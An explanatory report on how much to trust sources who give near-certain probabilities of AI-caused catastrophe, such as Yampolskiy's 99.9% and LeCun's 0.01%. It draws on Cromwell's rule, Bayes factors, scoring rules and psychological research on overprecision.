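# Should near-certainty about AI doom or AI safety lower a source's credibility?

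## The near-certain claims about AI catastrophe and what they mean

People who build, study or write about artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, a number known as p(doom). The term began as jargon in the online "rationalist" community around 2009 and reached the newspapers in 2023, when prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger. Most estimates fall between 5% and 90%, but a few are close to 0% or 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9% or higher. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put it below 0.01%.

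A listener from outside the field cannot check the argument behind either number, and being intelligent does not help much. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and that very intelligent people disagreed with him. The listener may be tempted to judge the speakers instead. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares the situation to a room of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which would lead most people to start doubting the cardiologists.

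### Probability, odds and calibration

Some probabilities are calculated by counting past cases. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened. A person's p(doom) is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how strongly they expect a catastrophe.

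The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain.

Odds show differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% more clearly than percentages do. Yampolskiy's 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1 for catastrophe. He has also given 99.999999%, which looks similar but means odds of about a hundred million to 1, a hundred thousand times higher. LeCun's figure means odds of at least 9,999 to 1 against catastrophe. The odds implied by Yampolskiy's lower figure and LeCun's upper limit differ by a factor of about ten million.

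*Not Even Wrong* objects to assigning any probability to AI catastrophe because no outcome could show the number to be mistaken. This is nearly right for a figure like 30%, which fits either outcome tolerably well, but it is less true of extreme figures. Yampolskiy gave humanity one chance in a thousand of still being in charge after a century, so if it is, that would count heavily against him. A catastrophe would count just as heavily against LeCun. Neither result would come in time to help people judge these claims now.

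In this report, "near-certainty" means a probability of about 99% or more, or of 1% or less, with 95% and 5% as borderline cases. An "alarmist" is someone who is near-certain that catastrophe will happen, and a "dismisser" is someone who is near-certain that it won't. Both terms are meant neutrally.

### Who has said what

These numbers reach most people second-hand, through news stories and lists. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* set Yampolskiy and LeCun side by side in April 2024, and Business Insider reported another figure from Yampolskiy two months later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, lists eleven people, of whom only those two fall beyond 99% or 1%. The main extreme figures are these:

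| Person | Stated figure | Wording or event, as reported | Date and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | "humanity being wiped out" | April 2024, TechRadar |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | extinction "within the next hundred years" | June 2024, Business Insider |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | above 95% | "doom", no further definition | no date; *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
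| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | below 0.01% | less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | April 2024, TechRadar |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 0% | no further definition | by June 2024; Cosmos Institute |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | about 0% | as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner | by December 2023 |

Yampolskiy's number varies the most, although his view has hardly changed. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the source of the *Business Insider* story, Fridman introduces him as a man at "99.99 and many more nines percent". Yampolskiy first asked what period the question covered. Fridman proposed a hundred years, and Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence, an AI system superior to all humans in every domain, to building a perpetual motion machine. In a later interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host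 offered him 99.99% and asked whether a few nines were missing. "Keep adding nines," he replied, because he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own. He said he stops short of 100% because his argument might contain a mistake, or humanity might decide not to build superintelligence. He has not retreated since. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, an interview from June 2026, uses 99.9% in its title, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave 99.99% in September.

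LeCun may have softened his position a little, or only changed his phrasing. *Axios* quotes him as calling any number a wild guess and the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Most people would rate nuclear war as more likely than a fatal asteroid, so the nuclear comparison allows a higher probability than his older asteroid comparison. Running lists updated as late as October 2026 still include the old entries for Andreessen and Booch. Taken literally, Andreessen's zero breaks Cromwell's rule, which advises never giving a matter of fact a probability of 0 or 1, but he may well have meant only "negligible". Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025, and its title gives no sign that he has changed his mind.

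### What AI researchers answer when someone asks them

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of the field in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in the leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across four such questions, according to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more.

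The group repeated the survey in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The commentator Richard Hanania reports what appear to be the results in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and three quarters put it at 25% or less. The remaining answers ranged up to 100%. Hanania dates the answers to December 2024, so they were almost two years old by the autumn of 2026.

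Hanania's conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything is too strong, given that three in four researchers answered 25% or below. The lower quartile only just meets the definition of a dismisser above, so a quarter of the researchers count as dismissers. Someone who distrusts every near-certain source would therefore have to mark down a large part of the profession, nearly all of them dismissers. Yampolskiy and LeCun are much more extreme. In odds, Yampolskiy's 99.9% is about 9,000 times higher than the median answer of 10%, and LeCun's limit is about 1,100 times lower.

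The same 2026 paper shows how much the choice of respondents and wording can matter. Its authors asked a version of the question to the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event began, the median answer was already in the 40% to 60% band. The authors think one likely reason is that the audience was self-selected. Another is that they had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which invites people to leave out whatever governments might do.

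### Different questions behind the numbers

Adding a word like that changes the question, so two people with different p(doom)s may disagree about AI, or they may have answered different questions.

People who estimate the chance of "doom" may have different events in mind. The word can mean the death of every human being, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) gives a 25% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2100. A journalist could truthfully present this researcher as a moderate or as close to an alarmist, depending on which figure they quoted. It is also unclear which outcomes Yampolskiy's near-certain estimate covers. When Fridman asked whether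 he meant literal extinction, he said he thought about many things, and mentioned worlds of mass suffering, worlds in which human life has lost its meaning, and one in which people are safe but live "like animals in a zoo". A 99.9% chance of at least one of these outcomes is a weaker claim than a 99.9% chance of extinction.

The period an estimate covers matters as much. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary at the top of the page says "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also quotes him, but a few lines later changes the period to "by 2030", which is only about four years. Comparing a ten-year figure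 with Yampolskiy's hundred-year one also requires a conversion. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would be about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Few people think the risk would stay constant. If nearly all of it falls in the years just after the first superintelligent system appears, the figure for the century could be little higher than the figure for that decade.

Then there is the matter of what the speaker assumes. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question. An overall probability of catastrophe has to combine the two:

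P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built)

Two people can agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be and still sound like opponents because they disagree about whether anyone will build it. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if somebody builds it, and both ignore other routes to disaster. One thinks it 95% likely that somebody will, so their overall estimate is about 90%. The other thinks it 5% likely, so theirs is about 5%. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes roughly the second position. It accepts the claim in the book's title but bets that nobody will manage to build superintelligence.

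The formula also shows that an alarmist who means the overall probability needs every link to hold, while a dismisser needs only one to be weak, either because nobody builds superintelligence or because it turns out to be safe. If catastrophe can come only through superintelligence, an overall 99.9% requires at least 99.9% confidence that somebody will build it. Yampolskiy's remarks leave it unclear whether his 99.9% is an overall probability or is conditional on superintelligence being built. "If we create general superintelligences, I don't see a good outcome" is a conditional claim. But he told *Digital Disruption* that his number is below 100% partly because humanity might hold back, which makes it an overall probability. In the same conversation he hoped that self-interest would persuade the people who run the laboratories to stop. It is hard to see how he can give that hope less than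 one chance in a thousand. A conditional 99.9% would not require any view about whether they will stop.

A low overall estimate may depend on assumptions about politics. In a review of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment through misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists the five probabilities multiplied to reach that figure: 90% that humanity builds such systems, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. Without the possibility of a shutdown, the result is 6.5%, and the 10% chance that humanity never builds the systems includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms objects to the reasoning "We might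 stop, therefore my P(doom) is low." He has a point where policy is concerned, because an estimate that is low because people are expected to intervene gives them no reason not to. A reader commenting on Hanania's article similarly says that some optimistic survey forecasts must already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology.

It can also be unclear whether a figure reflects only a person's own reasoning or also takes other people's views into account; Hinton has given a separate number for each. Because of these ambiguities, a listener who hears only "99.9%" or "below 0.01%" does not yet know what the speaker is certain of. The gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun might narrow if they agreed on the event, the date and the condition, but most of it would probably remain, since no plausible choice of definitions accounts for a ten-million-fold difference in odds.

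### The claim, the number and the source

Critics of extreme probabilities tend to conflate whether the claim is true, whether the probability is reasonable and whether the person who gave it deserves trust. These questions can have different answers. If a man is 99.9% sure that a coin will land heads, his probability is unreasonable, but his claim will still be true half the time. A structural engineer may exaggerate the chance that a bridge will fall this winter and still be the right person to ask about a crack in it.

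Harms insists that the book defends the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, which is different from the claim that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks that most non-experts who finish the book as pessimistic as its authors have made an error, because a single short book cannot justify so much confidence. He attributes the authors' own confidence to years of searching for solutions and finding none. He says that holding this confidence against them is an ad hominem with no bearing on the thesis.

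He is right for readers who can follow the technical argument. Gowers was in a different position when he agreed to join the panel, and so are most people who hear these numbers on the news. They have to rely largely on the fact that someone who has thought about the matter for a long time is very sure. That person's reliability is therefore part of the evidence, and it is fair to ask whether being so sure makes the person more or less reliable. Some people already use a rule of thumb. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

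Some sources give AI catastrophe a probability of 99.9% or 0.01%, though it has never happened and nobody can rehearse it. The argument for trusting them less is that people who feel this sure about such events are often wrong, or that the available evidence is too thin to justify their confidence. If so, the source has probably misjudged the evidence or is using the number for some purpose other than accuracy. A listener should then give less weight to the number, and perhaps to whatever else the source says about AI. The argument applies equally to Yampolskiy and LeCun, and a listener could accept that the number deserves less weight without discounting the source's other claims about AI.

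## What Cromwell's rule forbids, and how much evidence a near-certain number claims

The simplest objection to an extreme probability is Cromwell's rule, which reserves 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. *Logical Induction* (2016) explains that the statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If you set that probability at zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

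### Why a probability of zero never moves

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), P(E | H) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) for the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The revised probability is:

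P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

If P(H) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0, and so is the answer. If P(H) is 1, then P(not H) is 0, the second term at the bottom disappears, and the answer is 1. The evidence makes no difference in either case. (If the person had given the evidence itself a probability of 0, the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer at all.)

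Suppose a stranger has two ordinary coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads in a row. A bystander who thinks he picked at random starts with odds of 1 to 2 that it is the trick coin. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A head is twice as probable with the trick coin as with an ordinary one, so each head has a Bayes factor of 2 and doubles the odds. After three heads, the odds are 8 to 2, or 80%. A second bystander is sure the stranger would never cheat, and gives the trick coin a probability of 0. Doubling 0 gives 0, so even after a thousand heads she still believes the coin is fair.

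Cromwell's rule forbids only a literal 0% or 100%. It allows 99.9% and 0.01%, because evidence can still change both. If LeCun, at 0.01%, saw evidence 9,999 times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, he would have to move to even odds. Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, would need evidence that favors the opposite conclusion by a factor of 999. Lindley thought it respectable to put the chance that the moon is made of cheese at one in a million, a hundred times smaller than LeCun's limit. Anyone who objects to Yampolskiy's or LeCun's number has to argue that the evidence doesn't support one so extreme, and Cromwell's rule doesn't settle that.

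### Whether rationality requires the rule

Philosophers call a close relative of the rule "regularity". Hájek states its general form in *Staying Regular?* as the principle that if X is possible, its probability is positive. Versions differ in the kind of possibility they use, and *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) deliberately leaves that kind unspecified. David Lewis's 1980 version allows a credence (degree of belief) of 0 only for a proposition that is true in no possible world.

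One argument for regularity concerns learning. Pruss (2021) points out that a theory such as relativity ought to be open to confirmation, and that nobody can confirm a theory to which they have assigned credence zero. Another argument concerns betting. If Andreessen's probability of catastrophe were 0, he should be willing to give away a ticket that pays its holder a million dollars after a catastrophe, because he should regard it as worthless. He could lose by giving it away and could never gain. The money might be hard to collect after a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to any event. This argument is weaker than the usual betting arguments in probability theory, in which the irrational person loses money whatever happens.

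Infinite cases cause trouble for regularity. Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, gives two standard examples: an infinitely thin dart that hits one particular point, and a coin that lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses. Both are possible, yet the ordinary probability calculus gives both a probability of zero. Lewis and Brian Skyrms hoped to rescue regularity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied with a short argument about the coin, in which x is the probability of endless heads. Endless heads requires heads on the first toss, which has probability ½, and heads on every later toss. The later tosses form an endless sequence just like the original, so the probability that they all land heads is also x. Hence x = x/2, and the only solution is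 zero, with or without infinitesimals.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, also rejects the appeal to hyperreals. He calls a proposition "minuscule" if a person can't rule it out but any positive real number is clearly too high a probability for it. In his view, defenders of hyperreals wrongly assume that if two propositions both get probability zero, the theory can't distinguish them, when the rest of the mathematical structure can still mark one as possible and the other as impossible. He adds that hyperreals draw far more distinctions than anybody's beliefs contain.

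None of this supports a 0% probability of AI catastrophe. A dart can land on any of infinitely many points, but whether AI causes a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question. It is also implausible that every positive probability, however small, is clearly too high for catastrophe. Even Pruss, who takes the infinite cases seriously, concedes in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021) that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, though some other troublesome cases do. A philosopher can reject regularity as a universal law and still think a literal 0% or 100% for AI catastrophe is a mistake.

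### The evidence behind each figure

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky measures beliefs by the logarithm of their odds. On that scale, the distance between two beliefs is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Moving from 99.99% to 99.999% takes as much evidence as moving from even odds to 10 to 1, because both multiply the odds by ten. A probability of 1 has infinite odds, so no finite amount of evidence is enough to reach it. He therefore proposes not counting 0 and 1 as probabilities.

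The table applies this to the figures about AI, with one column starting from 10%, the median of the researchers' December 2024 answers that Hanania reports, and another from 50%. A factor marked "for" is how many times more probable the evidence must be if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and "against" means the reverse. Starting from 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, would roughly double the "for" factors in the 10% column and halve the "against" ones.

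| Stated probability | Odds of catastrophe | Bayes factor from 10% | Bayes factor from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.999999% | 99,999,999 to 1 | about 900 million for | about 100 million for |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 8,991 for | 999 for |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 891 for | 99 for |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 171 for | 19 for |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2.1 against | 19 against |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 11 against | 99 against |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1,111 against | 9,999 against |
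| exactly 0% or 100% | zero or infinite | no finite factor | no finite factor |

With the trick coin, someone who starts at 10% needs about ten heads in a row to reach 99%, thirteen to reach 99.9% and thirty to reach 99.999999%. Reaching LeCun's limit takes evidence about as strong as ten heads, but in the opposite direction. These amounts of evidence aren't absurd in themselves, but the factors multiply like this only when each piece of evidence is independent of the others, as coin tosses are. Ten arguments that share a doubtful premise can all fail if that premise is false.

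The strength of evidence needed to reach a near-certain number depends on the starting probability. From 10%, an alarmist at 99% needs evidence eighty times stronger than a dismisser at 1% does, but from 50%, both need equally strong evidence. So a critic who says that alarmists claim far more evidence than dismissers is assuming that catastrophe was unlikely to begin with. Researchers gave the 10% answer after seeing whatever evidence they had, so it isn't a neutral prior. Measured from there, the factor is the extra evidence that Yampolskiy or LeCun would need beyond what a typical researcher already has, or the extra weight he would have to give the same evidence.

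Yampolskiy's own two figures differ by five orders of magnitude in odds, as much as 0.1% and 99% do. If someone told one interviewer 0.1% and another 99%, people would assume he had changed his mind completely. In Yampolskiy's case, the most likely explanation is that he uses the nines for emphasis, so a listener loses little by taking both figures to mean "I am extremely sure."

A probability of 95%, by contrast, means odds of only 19 to 1. Going from the median researcher's 10% to 95% multiplies the odds by 171, and going from 95% to Yampolskiy's higher figure of 99.999999% multiplies them by about another five million. Newspaper lists that put Yudkowsky's "above 95%" next to "99.999999%" make the two look close, but if Yudkowsky's number is anywhere near 95%, its odds are much closer to the median researcher's than to Yampolskiy's.

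### When someone says zero

Most people who say "zero percent" in conversation are rounding. Someone who thinks in whole percentages says 0% for anything below half a percent, which means odds of at least 199 to 1 against. Reaching those odds from a starting point of 10% takes a Bayes factor of only 22. If Andreessen was rounding, his 0% doesn't break Cromwell's rule and may even be a weaker claim than LeCun's 0.01%. One could find out by asking him what would raise the number, because he was rounding if he can name something.

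The percentage scale seems to distort answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts, practised forecasters and members of the public about threats to humanity. When the public answered in percentages, the median chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. When people answered in odds, and were given examples of very rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Answers that change this much with the form of the question do not reflect a precise probability, and an exact-looking figure from a public speaker may be no firmer.

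Comparing a risk to another unlikely event can make a stronger claim than the speaker realises. LeCun, for example, has said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Common estimates put the chance of such a strike below one in a million per century, at least a hundred times lower than the 0.01% that lists give as his figure.

Booch's comparison, with all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner, is far more extreme. Take a small room with 1,000 moles of air, about 22 cubic metres. Roughly a fifth of that is oxygen, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ molecules. Let the "corner" be a generous one-eighth of the room. If the molecules move independently, each has a one-in-eight chance of being there at a given moment, so the probability that all of them are is

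(1/8)^(1.3 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−1.1 × 10²⁶)

As a decimal, this number has about a hundred trillion trillion zeros before its first nonzero digit. To justify it with coin tosses, Booch would have to toss a billion coins every second for about 12 billion years and see every one land the same way. The number is still positive, so he has obeyed Cromwell's rule, but it would still be ridiculous. He presumably meant that the idea isn't worth worrying about. It would be unfair to hold him to the calculation, but nobody should treat his comparison as an estimate.

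### What an extra nine is worth

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both are "proper", which means forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating exactly what they believe.

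| Stated probability | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 6.91 |
| 99.999999% | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 18.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves her Brier score by about 0.0001 if she is right and worsens it by about 0.018, some 180 times as much, if she is wrong. On the logarithmic score, she gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong, a ratio of roughly 250. The move improves her expected score only if her real probability is above 99.45% for the Brier score or 99.61% for the logarithmic score.

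The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer at 100% hardly more than a wrong answer at 99.9%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong answer at 100% is infinite and no later success can make up for it, so a forecaster scored this way has to obey Cromwell's rule to avoid that risk.

Nobody scores public statements about AI catastrophe in this way. Yampolskiy could go from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and Andreessen could say 0%, without any penalty if they turned out to be wrong. An extreme number given on a podcast therefore doesn't even show that the speaker was willing to risk a heavy penalty, as it would in a tournament.

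### Whether Yudkowsky breaks his own rule

Yudkowsky wrote two of the best-known popular defences of Cromwell's rule and later became famous for expecting doom. In *Infinite Certainty*, also from 2008, he explains that someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim is implying that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He doubts that people could manage this even for statements like "53 is a prime number". One reader objected that anyone can check 53 by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and may then reasonably be more than 99.99% sure. The objection seems right for arithmetic, where the check takes a few seconds, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence that way.

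Yudkowsky calculates that a person claiming 99.9999% confidence would need to make a million equally confident statements with about one mistake. At one statement every 20 seconds, for 16 hours a day, that takes about a year. At the same pace, the same test would take three and a half days for LeCun's 0.01% estimate of AI doom and 95 years for Yampolskiy's 99.999999%.

AI Impacts lists Yudkowsky's 2022 estimate that AI would kill literally everyone as "~1". If that meant 1, it would come close to breaking Cromwell's rule and so contradicting the essays, but the tilde could equally cover 97% or 99.99%. In a video, Hinton puts Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, denies this in a note and calls five nines "an insane degree of confidence". It also argues against single p(doom)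 figures and in favor of several, each assuming a different response by society.

The essays are therefore consistent with a figure somewhat above 95%. The book's unqualified title is consistent with them too, since *Infinite Certainty* allows a person to be only 99% confident that 2 + 2 is always and exactly 4.

Yudkowsky does set himself a demanding standard in the essays, though. By his test, 95% confidence means being wrong about once in twenty equally confident statements on questions as hard as this one. He writes that people who claim 99% confidence are not right 99% of the time. He declines to describe the experiments there, because he has seen readers use them to dismiss opinions they dislike and forget them when they consider their own. That warning applies to anyone who uses the same findings against him. Yampolskiy's higher figure implies odds a thousand times greater than those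 of the five nines described as insane on Yudkowsky's website.

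## How often people who feel nearly sure are wrong

For about half a century, psychologists have asked people questions with known answers, asked how sure they are, and counted the mistakes. People who say they are nearly certain usually turn out to be wrong much more often than they expect. Whether this counts against Yampolskiy and LeCun depends partly on what causes the mistakes, and psychologists still disagree about that.

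### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) complain that researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. Roughly 64% of the experiments they found dealt with overestimation and only 31% with overprecision.

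People can be overprecise, meaning too sure that their judgements are accurate, without being boastful. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, imagine a student who is sure she scored below 60% in an exam and came last in her class, when she actually got 75%, about the class average. She underrated her score and her rank, but was too sure of both estimates. A near-certain p(doom) raises only this question of overprecision. Someone who predicts doom can be modest about his own talents and still be too sure of his forecast. The finding that most drivers think they drive better than average, a common example of overconfidence, is irrelevant here because it concerns how people compare themselves with others.

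### Two ways to test it

Some researchers ask participants to estimate a figure, such as the length of the Nile, and then give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. Participants do this for many questions, because one answer isn't enough to judge their calibration. If a participant is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her ranges will contain the truth. If only four in ten do, her ranges are much too narrow.

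Others ask for an answer and a probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, for example, asked in the 1970s whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone with no idea has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the scale runs from 50% to 100%. Suppose a participant answers ten such questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if well calibrated | Actually right |
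|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 8.2 | 7 |

Her average confidence is 82% and she got 70% right, so she is overconfident by 12 percentage points. She also got one of her four "certain" answers wrong. Four answers are too few to prove anything about her, but researchers can pool the certain answers of many people.

Moore and Healy point out that this kind of test can't separate overprecision from overestimation, because someone who is too sure her answer is right also overestimates how well she did. Asking for ranges avoids this problem but has others.

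### What the experiments found

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) tested how often people are right when they feel virtually certain, in experiments that Plous (1993) describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Participants who said they were 100% sure were right only 70% to 85% of the time. In case they had misunderstood percentages, the researchers tried again with odds. They showed people pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked which killed more Americans and what the odds were that their answer was correct. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should have been right 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, people were right only 85% to 90% of the time. They remained overconfident after a twenty-minute lecture on odds, and most were willing to bet money on their answers.

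Being right 90% of the time means odds of 9 to 1. Between answers given at 100 to 1 and those given at a million to 1, the stated odds rose ten-thousandfold, while the actual odds of being right only doubled or tripled. The surest answers were right most often, so higher stated odds were somewhat informative, but the increase in accuracy was far smaller than the increase in stated odds implied.

People do worse when they give ranges. According to Moore and Healy, people's 90% ranges contain the correct answer less than half the time. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people questions about animals, such as how long a Bengal tiger lives. Each participant gave estimates and 90% ranges for 40 usable questions, and later did so again. The ranges contained the correct answer between 29.6% and 34.8% of the time,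 depending on the group and the round.

At the end, the researchers asked participants how many of the true values they thought were inside their ranges. The average answer was 61.7%, so people who had been told to give 90% ranges did not believe they had done so. The actual figure was about 32%, which means they recognised roughly half of the shortfall when asked directly. The half they missed is still a large error, but quoting only the hit rate makes people look about twice as mistaken about their accuracy as they were.

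In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), Albert Mannes and Don Moore tried to measure overprecision without asking for ranges or probabilities. They reasoned that people who are unsure should leave a margin for error. Someone who doesn't know how long the drive to the airport takes, for example, should set off early, because missing the plane is worse than waiting for it. They had people estimate the temperature in their own city on past dates and rewarded good guesses with lottery tickets. In one condition, a guess won if it was close to the truth on either side. In another, it won only if it was correct or somewhat too high, and in a third only if it was correct or somewhat too low (pay-offs quoted in Curry, *I know I'm right (?)*, 2013). Participants shifted their guesses in the right direction, but would have won significantly more by shifting further. Those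 who left too little margin also tended to give 90% ranges that were too narrow, which suggests that narrow ranges don't merely reflect confusion about how to give a range.

Professional scientists are also overconfident about their own measurements. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared older measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with more accurate later values, which fell outside the physicists' error bars too often. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, four times his stated error away. Physicists had more data, better instruments and more rivals looking for their mistakes than people forecasting the effects of superintelligence have.

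*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a recent national survey of trainee anaesthetists, found them underconfident on the whole. They answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident. Even so, 9.2% of their confident answers were wrong, and about half of the trainees gave at least one such answer. A cautious group can still contain many people who are sure of something false. Confidence was also informative, because only 63.3% of their other answers were right.

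### Neglecting the ways to be wrong

In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2022), Moore argues that people are too sure because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. When there are many, it is hard to consider them all, and the ones people overlook don't lower their confidence. An alarmist might find every known method of controlling a superintelligence inadequate but give little thought to whether anyone will build a superintelligence. A dismisser might decide that machines will never want to dominate anyone but not ask whether they could do great harm without wanting to.

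If this is right, making people consider the neglected possibilities should help. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the full range of possible outcomes into intervals and asked participants for the probability of each. This significantly reduced overprecision in all three experiments. In another study, described in Curry's excerpts, people gave 90% ranges for the prices of financial instruments three months ahead. Their ranges were on average 33% wider if they had also forecast the prices one and two months ahead.

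Telling people to imagine that they are wrong may not be enough. Gomilsek and colleagues told some participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The new ranges contained the true value no more often than the old ones, and slightly less often in one group. Participants in Haran's experiments had to consider every outcome because every interval was in front of them, whereas Gomilsek's could think of one or two weak reasons for doubt and move on. Yampolskiy sensibly allows for a mistake in his own argument, but he may have thought as little about what the mistake could be as Gomilsek's participants did about theirs.

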